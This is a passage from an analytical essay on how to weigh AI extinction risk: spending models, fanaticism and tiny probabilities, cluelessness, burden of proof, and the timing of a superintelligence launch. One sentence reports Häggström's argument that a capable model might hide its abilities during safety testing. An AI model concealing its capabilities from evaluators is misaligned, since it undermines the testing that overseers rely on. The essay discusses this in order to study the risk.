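Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more. δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of a person's future life, measured in years of present consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million, V is about 180. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 2% of income.

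In the full model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, the period lasts ten years, and spending can remove at most half of the risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Assumption changed | Recommended share of GDP per year |
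|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| The period lasts 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. When Jones also counted one future generation as large as the present one, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of runs with no recommended spending fell to 15%. Even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

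The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life. At that value, removing all of the removable risk, which is half a percentage point, would be worth $50,000 per person. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it a year for ten years would cost about $134,000, and it would remove only two-thirds of that risk. Jones appears to count all ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

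If all ten years count as a cost, the baseline inputs justify spending only if the risk is above about 2.5%. At a risk of 5%, they justify spending about 8% of GDP a year. A 5% risk is plausible, since the AI researchers in a survey Jones cites gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the simulations use the same equation with risks of up to 2%, so their averages are probably too high as well.

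The case for increasing current spending does not depend on those averages. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion, then spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about one in 3.4 million. Greaves and MacAskill guess that it would lower the risk by one in 100,000, well above that threshold. On Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by only about one in nine million, too little to justify the cost. Better evidence about how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk would do more to settle the question than any estimate of the future population.

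### What longtermism still changes

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports, with one addition. Their main reason is that the usual longtermist argument would justify too much. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should accept enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries to stay out of slightly dangerous fields. Voters would reject such policies, and fear of them might turn voters against longtermists altogether.

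A longtermist could avoid these conclusions by accepting limits on what governments may force people to give up. But a finance ministry could not work out from such limits how much to pay for a given reduction in risk, as it can from cost-benefit analysis.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that the more extreme policy would add little safety, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and later ones have less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, which makes a 1% risk overall. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point from that overall risk, but halving the other afterwards removes only a quarter of a point.

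Shulman and Thornley's claim is plausible for laboratory safety and disease monitoring, but they don't estimate how much risk would remain. It is doubtful for AI if the most effective measure is a long delay. They themselves count very cautious regulation among the burdens of a strong longtermist policy, because people might miss out on cures for diseases.

The argument from future generations adds something only about disasters that leave survivors. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats a catastrophe that kills everyone as about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of people, a ranking Parfit wanted to overturn. It therefore gives little reason to build refuges where a small group could survive and later rebuild. On Ord's estimates, it also gives work on nuclear war more priority relative to work on AI than a longtermist would, because a full-scale nuclear war is fairly likely this century (5%)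 but very unlikely to end humanity's prospects (0.1%).

Shulman and Thornley suggest funding refuges with what citizens would willingly give for the sake of future generations. A contribution of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Some evidence suggests that arguments could increase this willingness. In a survey they cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. In the discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Alexander also admits to thinking that extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths.

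The sharpest disagreement is over gambles that could benefit people alive today. MacAskill, replying to Alexander's essay, warned that people who care about AI only for the present generation's sake might decide that the possible benefits, perhaps including vastly longer lives, outweigh a small risk of extinction, and so want AI sooner. Bostrom's 2026 models and an earlier model by Jones show that this worry is realistic.

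Suppose a developer can lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points before launching a superintelligence. If this requires testing that costs $10 billion but causes no delay, everyone should favour it, since the reduction in risk is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans alone. Now suppose it requires a year's delay, and the system would have prevented a quarter of the roughly 62 million deaths that year. The delay saves eight million living people in expectation, but about fifteen million people die whom the system would have saved. Someone who counts only the living should therefore launch without the delay. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, the same delay saves 100 billion lives in expectation, so a longtermist should wait.

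The two would agree again if the delay lasted only a month, because it would lead to about 1.3 million deaths. They would also agree if a year's delay lowered the risk by a full percentage point, which would save 80 million living people in expectation.

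## Acting on uncertain and speculative probabilities

Whether a year's delay is worth the lives it costs can depend on whether it lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point or by a whole one. With no past launches to learn from, nobody can measure the difference. Doubts about resting a duty on such numbers can concern any of three situations:

- The catastrophe itself is very improbable. On a figure that Greaves and MacAskill cite, an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide has about a 1 in 150 million chance of hitting the Earth this century.
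- The catastrophe is fairly probable, but one person can hardly affect it. A voter in a national election has a similar problem.
- Nobody has good grounds for any particular probability, high or low.

Well-known estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe run from Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious 0.1% a century to Hubinger's more than 10% within a decade. If any of them is right, an AI catastrophe is far more likely than an asteroid strike, and a government or a leading developer might change the risk by whole percentage points. Someone who gives $10,000 to safety research changes it by about one in ten billion, so donors, like voters, have only a tiny chance of affecting the outcome. All these estimates are judgments, so everyone lacks good grounds for the probabilities they act on. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a billion has to ask whether enormous stakes can make up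 for tiny odds.

### A millionth of a percentage point

Bostrom argued in 2013 that they can. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, even a cut of a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth a hundred times as much as saving a million people:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ = 100 × 1,000,000

Thorstad's objection about cumulative risk is a good reason to use a number smaller than 10¹⁶, but it doesn't settle whether to multiply tiny probabilities by vast stakes at all.

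In his second, more extreme example, Bostrom gives a future of 10⁵² lives only a 1% chance and considers reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The expected gain is 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom gives the answer as a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰, which is ten billion times too low. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, and that is a reason to be uneasy about the method, because with stakes this large almost any probability above zero leads to the same conclusion.

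Häggström points out that even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He thinks the chance is greater than 10⁻³⁰. On Bostrom's largest estimate of the number of future lives, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of losing the future amounts to 10²² expected deaths, so anyone who took this calculation literally would have to avoid crossing streets.

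### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises to repay him in extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep such a promise. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected return is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

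The mugger's offer is finite, so Pascal cannot blame the mathematics of infinity. A better reply might be that larger promises are less believable. He says this about money earlier in the story, when he doubts that the mugger could repay 20,000 livres. His mistake may be that he later agrees to a single probability for every promise, however large. But the reply works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and it is hard to explain why it always would.

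Eliezer Yudkowsky invented and named Pascal's mugging. In his version, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version without magic, in which a stranger in a pub wants a pint. The argument for buying the pint relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action affects humanity's long-term future.

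Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the willingness to give up a large, certain good for a chance of a greater one, however small the chance, if the greater good is vast enough. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gives the example of a donor with $2,000, who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of an exotic form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. It has the higher expected value, and would still have it if the malaria donation saved a billion people.

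### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is difficult to reject. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he keeps offering to multiply the years by ten for another 0.1% cut in the probability.

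| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory ranks the last ticket above the first, which is very nearly what Wilkinson means by fanaticism. A timid theory implies that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. A non-transitive theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

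Timidity can conflict with plausible judgments about some cases, even though it sounds like common sense. Imagine a rescue machine with a 10% chance of working, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer alters it so that, when it works, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is surely an improvement, as is a further change that raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final machine is better than the original, but a timid theory can imply that it isn't.

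Timid theories can also make a choice depend on things the choice cannot affect. Suppose there is an upper limit to how much value the world can contain. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would then matter less if enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies. Wilkinson similarly objects that a donor should not need to study how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing a charity.

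Recklessness has its own paradoxes. Suppose a gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, although every prize is finite. A reckless person who had just won any prize would therefore swap it for another turn at the same gamble. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on very weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Religious promises of eternal life could then outweigh every ordinary consideration, including the survival of humanity for a billion years.

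Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. In one of his arguments, he supposes that some sure gain is at least as good as a tiny chance of any gain, however large. If that tiny chance can still be better than a smaller sure gain, then multiplying all the values by the same number can reverse the ranking, even though the structure of the choice is the same. If it can't be better than even the most trivial sure gain, then for some pair of almost identical probabilities, an astronomical gain at the lower probability is no better than a trivial gain at the higher one.

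He also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* grants that first reactions to small probabilities are unreliable but argues that reflection strengthens the case against fanaticism. The experiments are evidence that people wrongly ignore risks of 1%, but they are much weaker evidence about odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which are far too small for any experiment to test.

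The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) takes a third position, that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people can then put it aside without being irrational. This seems reasonable as a reply to the devil. It is harder to apply to the choice of whether to launch a superintelligence, because the stakes are very high either way and someone still has to choose.

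### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a modern version, arguing that you only live once. Taking long shots is a good policy for someone who can repeat them until one succeeds, but nobody lives long enough to do that. Wilkinson replies that the world's fate depends on countless people's decisions, so some long shots will succeed. This reply is less convincing for extinction, because humanity also lives only once and cannot average its results over many attempts.

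The proposal needs careful wording, because almost any outcome is improbable if described in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten more happy years consists of countless ways those years might go, each with a minute probability. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a version that ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the improbable extremes, except to break ties. But the threshold is still a problem, because creating one life with a probability just above it would be at least as good as creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

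Whether someone who ignores small probabilities should count a donation to reduce AI risk depends on which probabilities they ignore. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a donation lowers it by one in ten billion. Catastrophe and survival are both far too likely to ignore, and the donation makes survival slightly more likely. The donation therefore still counts if one ignores only improbable outcomes, but not if one ignores improbable *differences* made by one's own act. According to a summary of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, work on existential risk usually has this form, unlike a bet on a miracle. Tarsney returns to the subject in a short book, *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026).

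Ignoring small chances of making a difference can be disastrous when many people do it. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen imagines several defences against an approaching asteroid. If a million interceptors each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of deflecting it, launching them all would give a 63% chance of success. But if each operator ignored such a small chance, nobody would launch an interceptor.

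Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for the usual longtermist projects without also undermining that for voting, seatbelts or safer nuclear reactors. Greaves and MacAskill note that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seatbelt. On their figures, $1 billion of AI safety spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is at least ten times that risk. The chance that a $10,000 donation prevents one is far smaller than any that people ordinarily act on, even the one-in-a-billion benefit of a seatbelt on a one-mile drive. Greaves and MacAskill call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, though they tentatively think it survives. The worry is serious for small donors but has little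 force against a government or developer that could change the risk by a percentage point.

### Numbers without good grounds

A risk that is hard to quantify may still be large. Bostrom argues that when an analysis finds a very low risk, most of the real danger may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose a study puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the study's figure. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates, since an argument for near-certain doom may also be flawed.

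Häggström describes an occasion when people acted despite such doubts. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The test went ahead, although the people in charge did not know, as we do now, that this was impossible. In a later report, the physicists found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

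Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that warnings about AI rarely contain what a risk analyst would need. A common formula defines risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. The exposure is enormous, but "AI" is a vague hazard, and few people explain exactly what makes humanity vulnerable to it. If the danger is an engineered virus, epidemiologists are better placed to say whether one could kill everybody, and public health would need more money with or without AI. The demand for better evidence is fair, but a factor in the formula isn't zero just because it is unknown. Benthall's suggestion also applies less well to a system that seeks power in ways its makers did not foresee.

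### Cluelessness

Sometimes nobody knows whether an effect is good or bad, which is a worse problem than not knowing its size. Greaves distinguished two versions of this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping someone across a road may slightly alter when other people meet and conceive children, and so lead centuries later to the birth of a tyrant, or of someone who would have stopped one. This is simple cluelessness, because we have no reason to expect one result more than the other, so the two cancel out in expectation.

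In complex cases, there are reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria affects population, economic growth and politics, and each of these might make later catastrophes more or less likely. Our inability to add up these effects does not mean that they cancel out. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) examines what follows if a reasonable person should hold a range of probabilities here instead of a single one. On one plausible rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative does better on every probability in the range. Mogensen argues that we may then be unable to say even that giving to a malaria charity is better than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children.

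Safety research can raise the same difficulty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop it to make systems do what people want. The method also made chatbots much more useful, which drew money into building stronger models.

Suppose a similar project would lower the risk from superintelligence by 3 in 10,000 but bring the launch forward by six months. Each month of lost preparation might add from 0.1 to 1 in 10,000 to the risk. The project's net effect lies between a reduction of 2.4 in 10,000 and an increase of 3 in 10,000. With 10¹⁴ future people at stake, its expected effect ranges from 24 billion lives saved to 30 billion lost. On the rule Mogensen considers, funding the project and refusing to fund it are both permissible, so the number of future people creates no duty either way.

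Greaves and MacAskill agree that under simple cluelessness the unknown effects cancel out, and say it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They also consider the objection that we may be missing something crucial. For example, a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without any idea of what science would achieve. They answer that we can reserve some probability for possibilities we have not thought of and still act reasonably on present evidence. They also doubt that any reasonable range of probabilities would include values low enough to make AI safety work less effective than bednets.

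These replies work best for research with no obvious way to backfire, and are weaker for the project above, where a reasonable range includes harm. Mogensen's argument needs only the admission that the evidence cannot settle which effect is larger, not the claim that success and failure are equally likely. Greaves and MacAskill list the treatment of cluelessness among the weakest points in their case. They suggest that society could fund research into which interventions work, or save money until it knows more.

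Someone who cares about all the consequences still faces this problem if they fund bednets instead. Bostrom thinks the direct benefit of saving even a billion lives would almost certainly matter less than the effect on existential risk, which might be good or bad.

### Deciding without firm probabilities

A common way to get a usable number is to average experts' estimates, but the result depends on the type of average. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century that range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. The ordinary average of those two figures is about 1 in 100. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 1 in 5,500. An ordinary average depends mostly on the highest estimate, while a geometric mean gives low estimates much more influence and is zero if any estimate is zero. Neither method makes the estimates better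 supported, and experts who rely on the same arguments add less information than experts who reason independently.

Some people prefer to avoid options whose probabilities are unclear, which decision theorists call ambiguity aversion. Most of us, for example, would rather bet on an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Ambiguity aversion seems to favour bednets, whose effects researchers have measured.

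Greaves and MacAskill think this reasoning confuses uncertainty about one's own contribution with uncertainty about the overall outcome. Suppose you will receive $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, and someone offers you a free $100 bet on black from either urn. Betting on the unknown urn seems more ambiguous, but if you bet on the same ball, you are guaranteed $100 whatever the urn's mixture. Humanity's chance of survival is already ambiguous, and safety work need not make it more so. They also think ambiguity aversion is irrational, though some philosophers defend it.

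The precautionary principle is a more familiar guide for governments. The Rio Declaration of 1992 adopted a mild form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This form supports testing AI systems before anyone has proved them dangerous, but it does not settle how much to give up for safety. A stronger form prohibits an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

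The most extreme rule related to the principle is maximin, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. Bostrom rejects it because every option could end in extinction, if only through some freak event in physics. Maximin would then require us to do whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is coming, such as partying. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower rule. It applies maximin only to realistic outcomes, and only when probabilities are unreliable, people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end unacceptably. Waiting for safer AI may fit those conditions for someone young and healthy, but not for someone dying of a disease that AI might cure, because waiting guarantees them nothing acceptable.

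Precaution can therefore count against giving up AI as well as against launching it. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from other threats. If launching and never launching each carry a risk somewhere between 1% and 20%, a rule of avoiding the worst plausible number gives no reason to prefer either. A short delay carries much less risk than never launching. If engineered pandemics carry a 3% risk per century, as Ord estimates, waiting a year exposes humanity to only about 0.03 percentage points of that risk. The danger of doing without AI is thus a much stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a pause.

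### Who has to prove what

Häggström puts the burden of proof on AI developers, who should show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. Sceptics often put it on the people who predict extinction. Both demands can be reasonable, because the sceptics' demand concerns what to believe and Häggström's concerns what to do. Anyone who says that AI will probably kill us should provide evidence. But an aircraft maker has to show that a new plane is safe before passengers board, even if nobody has shown that it will crash. Developers also know their systems best and profit from releasing them, and nobody could reverse extinction if they were wrong about the risk.

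Developers may be unable to prove that a model is safe. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that a capable model might hide its abilities during testing. If developers can't prove safety, requiring proof would amount to a ban of unknown length. A workable rule has to state how much risk is acceptable from all releases combined. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of human extinction, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases.

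People who want to block a launch also have to justify their position, and a longer delay needs a stronger justification. Doubts about a system's safety may be enough to justify waiting a year while researchers test it. To justify waiting for decades, they would have to show that the extra time is likely to make the eventual launch safer, and that the gain is worth the deaths and other dangers in the meantime.

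## Delay against extinction risk when all future lives count

If all future lives count, most of the loss from waiting for safer AI comes from lives that would have been lived in space and never are. The people who die during the wait are a small part of it. Comparing this loss with the loss from extinction leads to the conclusion that developers should not rush, even though the loss from delay alone seems large enough to justify haste.

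### Astronomical waste

An advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars, which now goes unused, to support happy lives. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many of those lives humanity forgoes by settling space later. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion biological people could live around an average star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time. Each century of delay would then mean 10²³ fewer lives of a hundred years, or more than ten trillion fewer a second. If minds can run on computers, Bostrom estimates the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

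On these numbers, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could. The argument has force for anyone, utilitarian or not, who gives each good life full weight regardless of how many others there are or how far in the future it is lived.

Bostrom nevertheless argues for safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades forgoes only a sliver of the future, while extinction forgoes all of it. Suppose the future contains T usable years, all equally valuable. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of that value. Raising the chance of extinction by Δp loses a fraction Δp of it in expectation. The two losses are equal when

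d = Δp × T

With a billion usable years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or ten million, years. Counting biological lives gives the same answer, since a year's delay forgoes 10²¹ lives and an extra percentage point of extinction risk forgoes an expected 10²⁸. A one-year pause is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion and does no harm beyond the lost time. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". He adds that someone who cares only about existing people would also have to care about speed, because those people must live long enough to benefit.

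The exchange rate depends on the expected value of the future. Bostrom thinks the argument still holds with some discounting, but a pure time preference of 1% a year would be far too much. A year's delay would then reduce the future's value by about 1%, so reducing extinction risk by a percentage point would justify only about one year of delay. A permanently high risk has a similar effect. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century, as in one of Thorstad's examples, its expected future would be about four centuries long, and a percentage point would justify about four years of delay. The figure of ten million years rests on the assumption that the danger will pass.

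### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom later turned this conclusion into maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Applied to AI, the rule favours waiting for as long as waiting makes such an outcome more likely. The rule ignores both how soon the outcome arrives and how good it is. The exchange rate justifies ignoring the timing, but ignoring the quality is harder to defend.

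*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a counterexample to Maxipok. In the example, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without this government would be worth 100 provided humanity survives, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Maxipok still favours accepting it, because doing so removes the risk of extinction.

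The paper splits the value of an action into two parts:

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x stands for taking the action and b for doing nothing useful. The world government gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 by making survival more likely, which is all that maxipok counts, but it loses 1 × 5 = 5 by making the future worse, for a net loss of 4.

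Bostrom has defended the rule by suggesting that likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between, because any civilisation that gets past a certain moral threshold might gradually approach the best one possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that groups with different values could divide space between them, which would leave the future anywhere between worthless and ideal. A dictator might also learn what is good and not care about it. One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum version of the argument, replies that most permanent mistakes of this kind would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, so they would count as existential catastrophes themselves. That may be true of many dictatorships, but it doesn't answer the world government example, where the loss is only 5%.

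A permanent 5% loss of value is as bad as a 50-million-year delay by Bostrom's exchange rate, so the institutions that a pause leaves behind could matter much more than its length.

### Background risk and the best time to launch

The exchange rate also leaves out what might go wrong while humanity waits. If the background risk from pandemics, war and other dangers is 0.1% a year, one year of that risk reduces the expected value of the future as much as a million years of lost time would. The harm from delay is then no longer negligible, and past some point further waiting does more harm than good.

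Binder (2021) finds that point with a simple model, which Bostrom summarises in his 2026 paper. Humanity faces a background existential risk of h a year until it launches superintelligence. The launch carries a transition risk p, which safety work reduces at a proportional rate s. If the launch succeeds, the background risk ends. The chance of getting through both dangers with a launch at time t is

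e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

Consider waiting slightly longer. The extra background risk, per year of waiting, is h, but it costs something only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is h × (1 − p). The gain is the fall in transition risk, s × p. Early on, when p is large, the gain may well exceed the loss. As p falls, the gain shrinks and the loss grows. The best time to launch is when they are equal:

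s × p = h × (1 − p), so p = h/(h + s)

For illustration only, let h be 0.1%, s be 10%, and p start at 20%. The best time to launch is when p has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, which takes about 30 years. Waiting that long raises humanity's chance of surviving both dangers from 80% to 96%. Further delay lowers that chance slowly, and it would return to 80% only after a total wait of about 220 years.

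The table shows how the answer changes with other inputs, with p still starting at 20%.

| Background risk (h) | Rate of safety progress (s) | Risk at launch | Best delay | Chance of getting through both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 50% a year | 0.2% | 9 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 79 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% or less | 20% | none | 80% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
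| 2.5% or more | 10% | 20% | none | 80% |

Slower safety progress lengthens the best delay, because the risk takes longer to fall, until progress is so slow that waiting is no longer worthwhile. A stall in safety work is a reason to launch only if it is likely to last. Suppose the work proceeds at 10% a year for ten years and then stops permanently. The transition risk stays at about 7%, and it is best to launch at once, which gives a 92% chance of surviving both dangers. If the work will resume after another ten years, it is better to wait and launch in year 40, when the risk has fallen to 1%, which gives a 95% chance.

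Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI come to about 7% a century, so a background risk of 0.1% a year is plausible. But a government that feared for its own survival might use a much higher number. If it believed it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it would accept a 9% transition risk, although 1% would be best for humanity.

The model also depends on superintelligence ending the background risk. If the world stayed just as dangerous after a successful launch, safety would be no reason to accept any transition risk.

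Binder's background risk does not depend on AI, but during a real pause some dangerous AI systems would already exist. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) therefore separates the danger of building stronger systems, which stops during a pause, from the danger of running the present ones, which continues but falls as researchers learn more. Its baseline assumption is a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed. In the model, a year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If developers did that research before continuing, the chance of catastrophe from the rest of development would fall to about 39%. The model puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months of development, so a late pause would mean spending the extra time alongside systems that were already very dangerous.

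### The argument for faster growth

Background risk also underlies an argument for speeding up technology in general. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner argued that if richer societies spend more on safety, faster growth would raise the risk at first but take humanity through the dangerous period sooner. He concluded that even a short stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's long-run prospects, but that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

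A later paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), begins with a simpler version that leaves out spending on safety. Each level of technology carries some yearly risk, and the danger of passing through it grows with both that risk and the years spent there. For example, a stage with a 0.5% yearly risk carries a 26% chance of catastrophe if it lasts 60 years and 14% if it lasts 30. In one simulation, the yearly risk today is 0.1% and rising. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%, although the yearly risk is higher just after the leap than before.

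A world that stagnates keeps facing its present level of risk. At a risk of 0.1% a year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Returning to an earlier state would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924, when the risk may have been much lower. People would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

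The full model adds a society that chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. Technology itself raises the risk unless society restrains its use, which was not the case in the version Thorstad criticised. Whether society restrains technology enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption loses value too slowly, society never gives up enough of it for safety, and a catastrophe eventually happens.

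Several other assumptions limit what the argument shows about AI. One is that everything speeds up equally. If AI advances faster while regulators and safety researchers keep their old pace, the result can reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve only with time, and speeding up the rest of technology reduces the chance of survival to zero.

The growth argument also requires that the danger come from living with a technology rather than from introducing it. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, inventing faster leaves the total risk unchanged, and if hurrying makes each invention more dangerous, it raises the total. Launching a superintelligence looks more like introducing a technology than living with one, so the argument gives little support for launching it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are not a case against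 regulating risky technologies.

Their most favourable results assume that society responds well to danger. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that the fear of being conquered can drive people to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Competition between companies can have a similar effect. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They find that in a large enough market, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Wealth won't make such firms careful unless their incentives change.

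Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) raises a different doubt, that speeding up progress could also bring forward humanity's end. If humanity will end on a fixed date, say because the sun burns out, then moving all progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final, higher one. But if progress itself will cause the end, perhaps through some fatal invention, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity loses a year at today's quality of life without gaining a better one later.

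This is compatible with the growth argument. Skipping a year loses that year's value but also avoids its background risk. If that risk is 0.1%, skipping the year is worthwhile when the future is worth more than a thousand such years. But if the risk comes from a fatal invention that arrives at some level of technology, reaching that level sooner doesn't reduce it. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. They assume that at least one risky technology already exists, which seems hard to deny.

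### Whether a pause is almost free

If all future lives count, the time lost to a pause of a few years hardly matters compared with whether the pause makes a permanent loss more or less likely.

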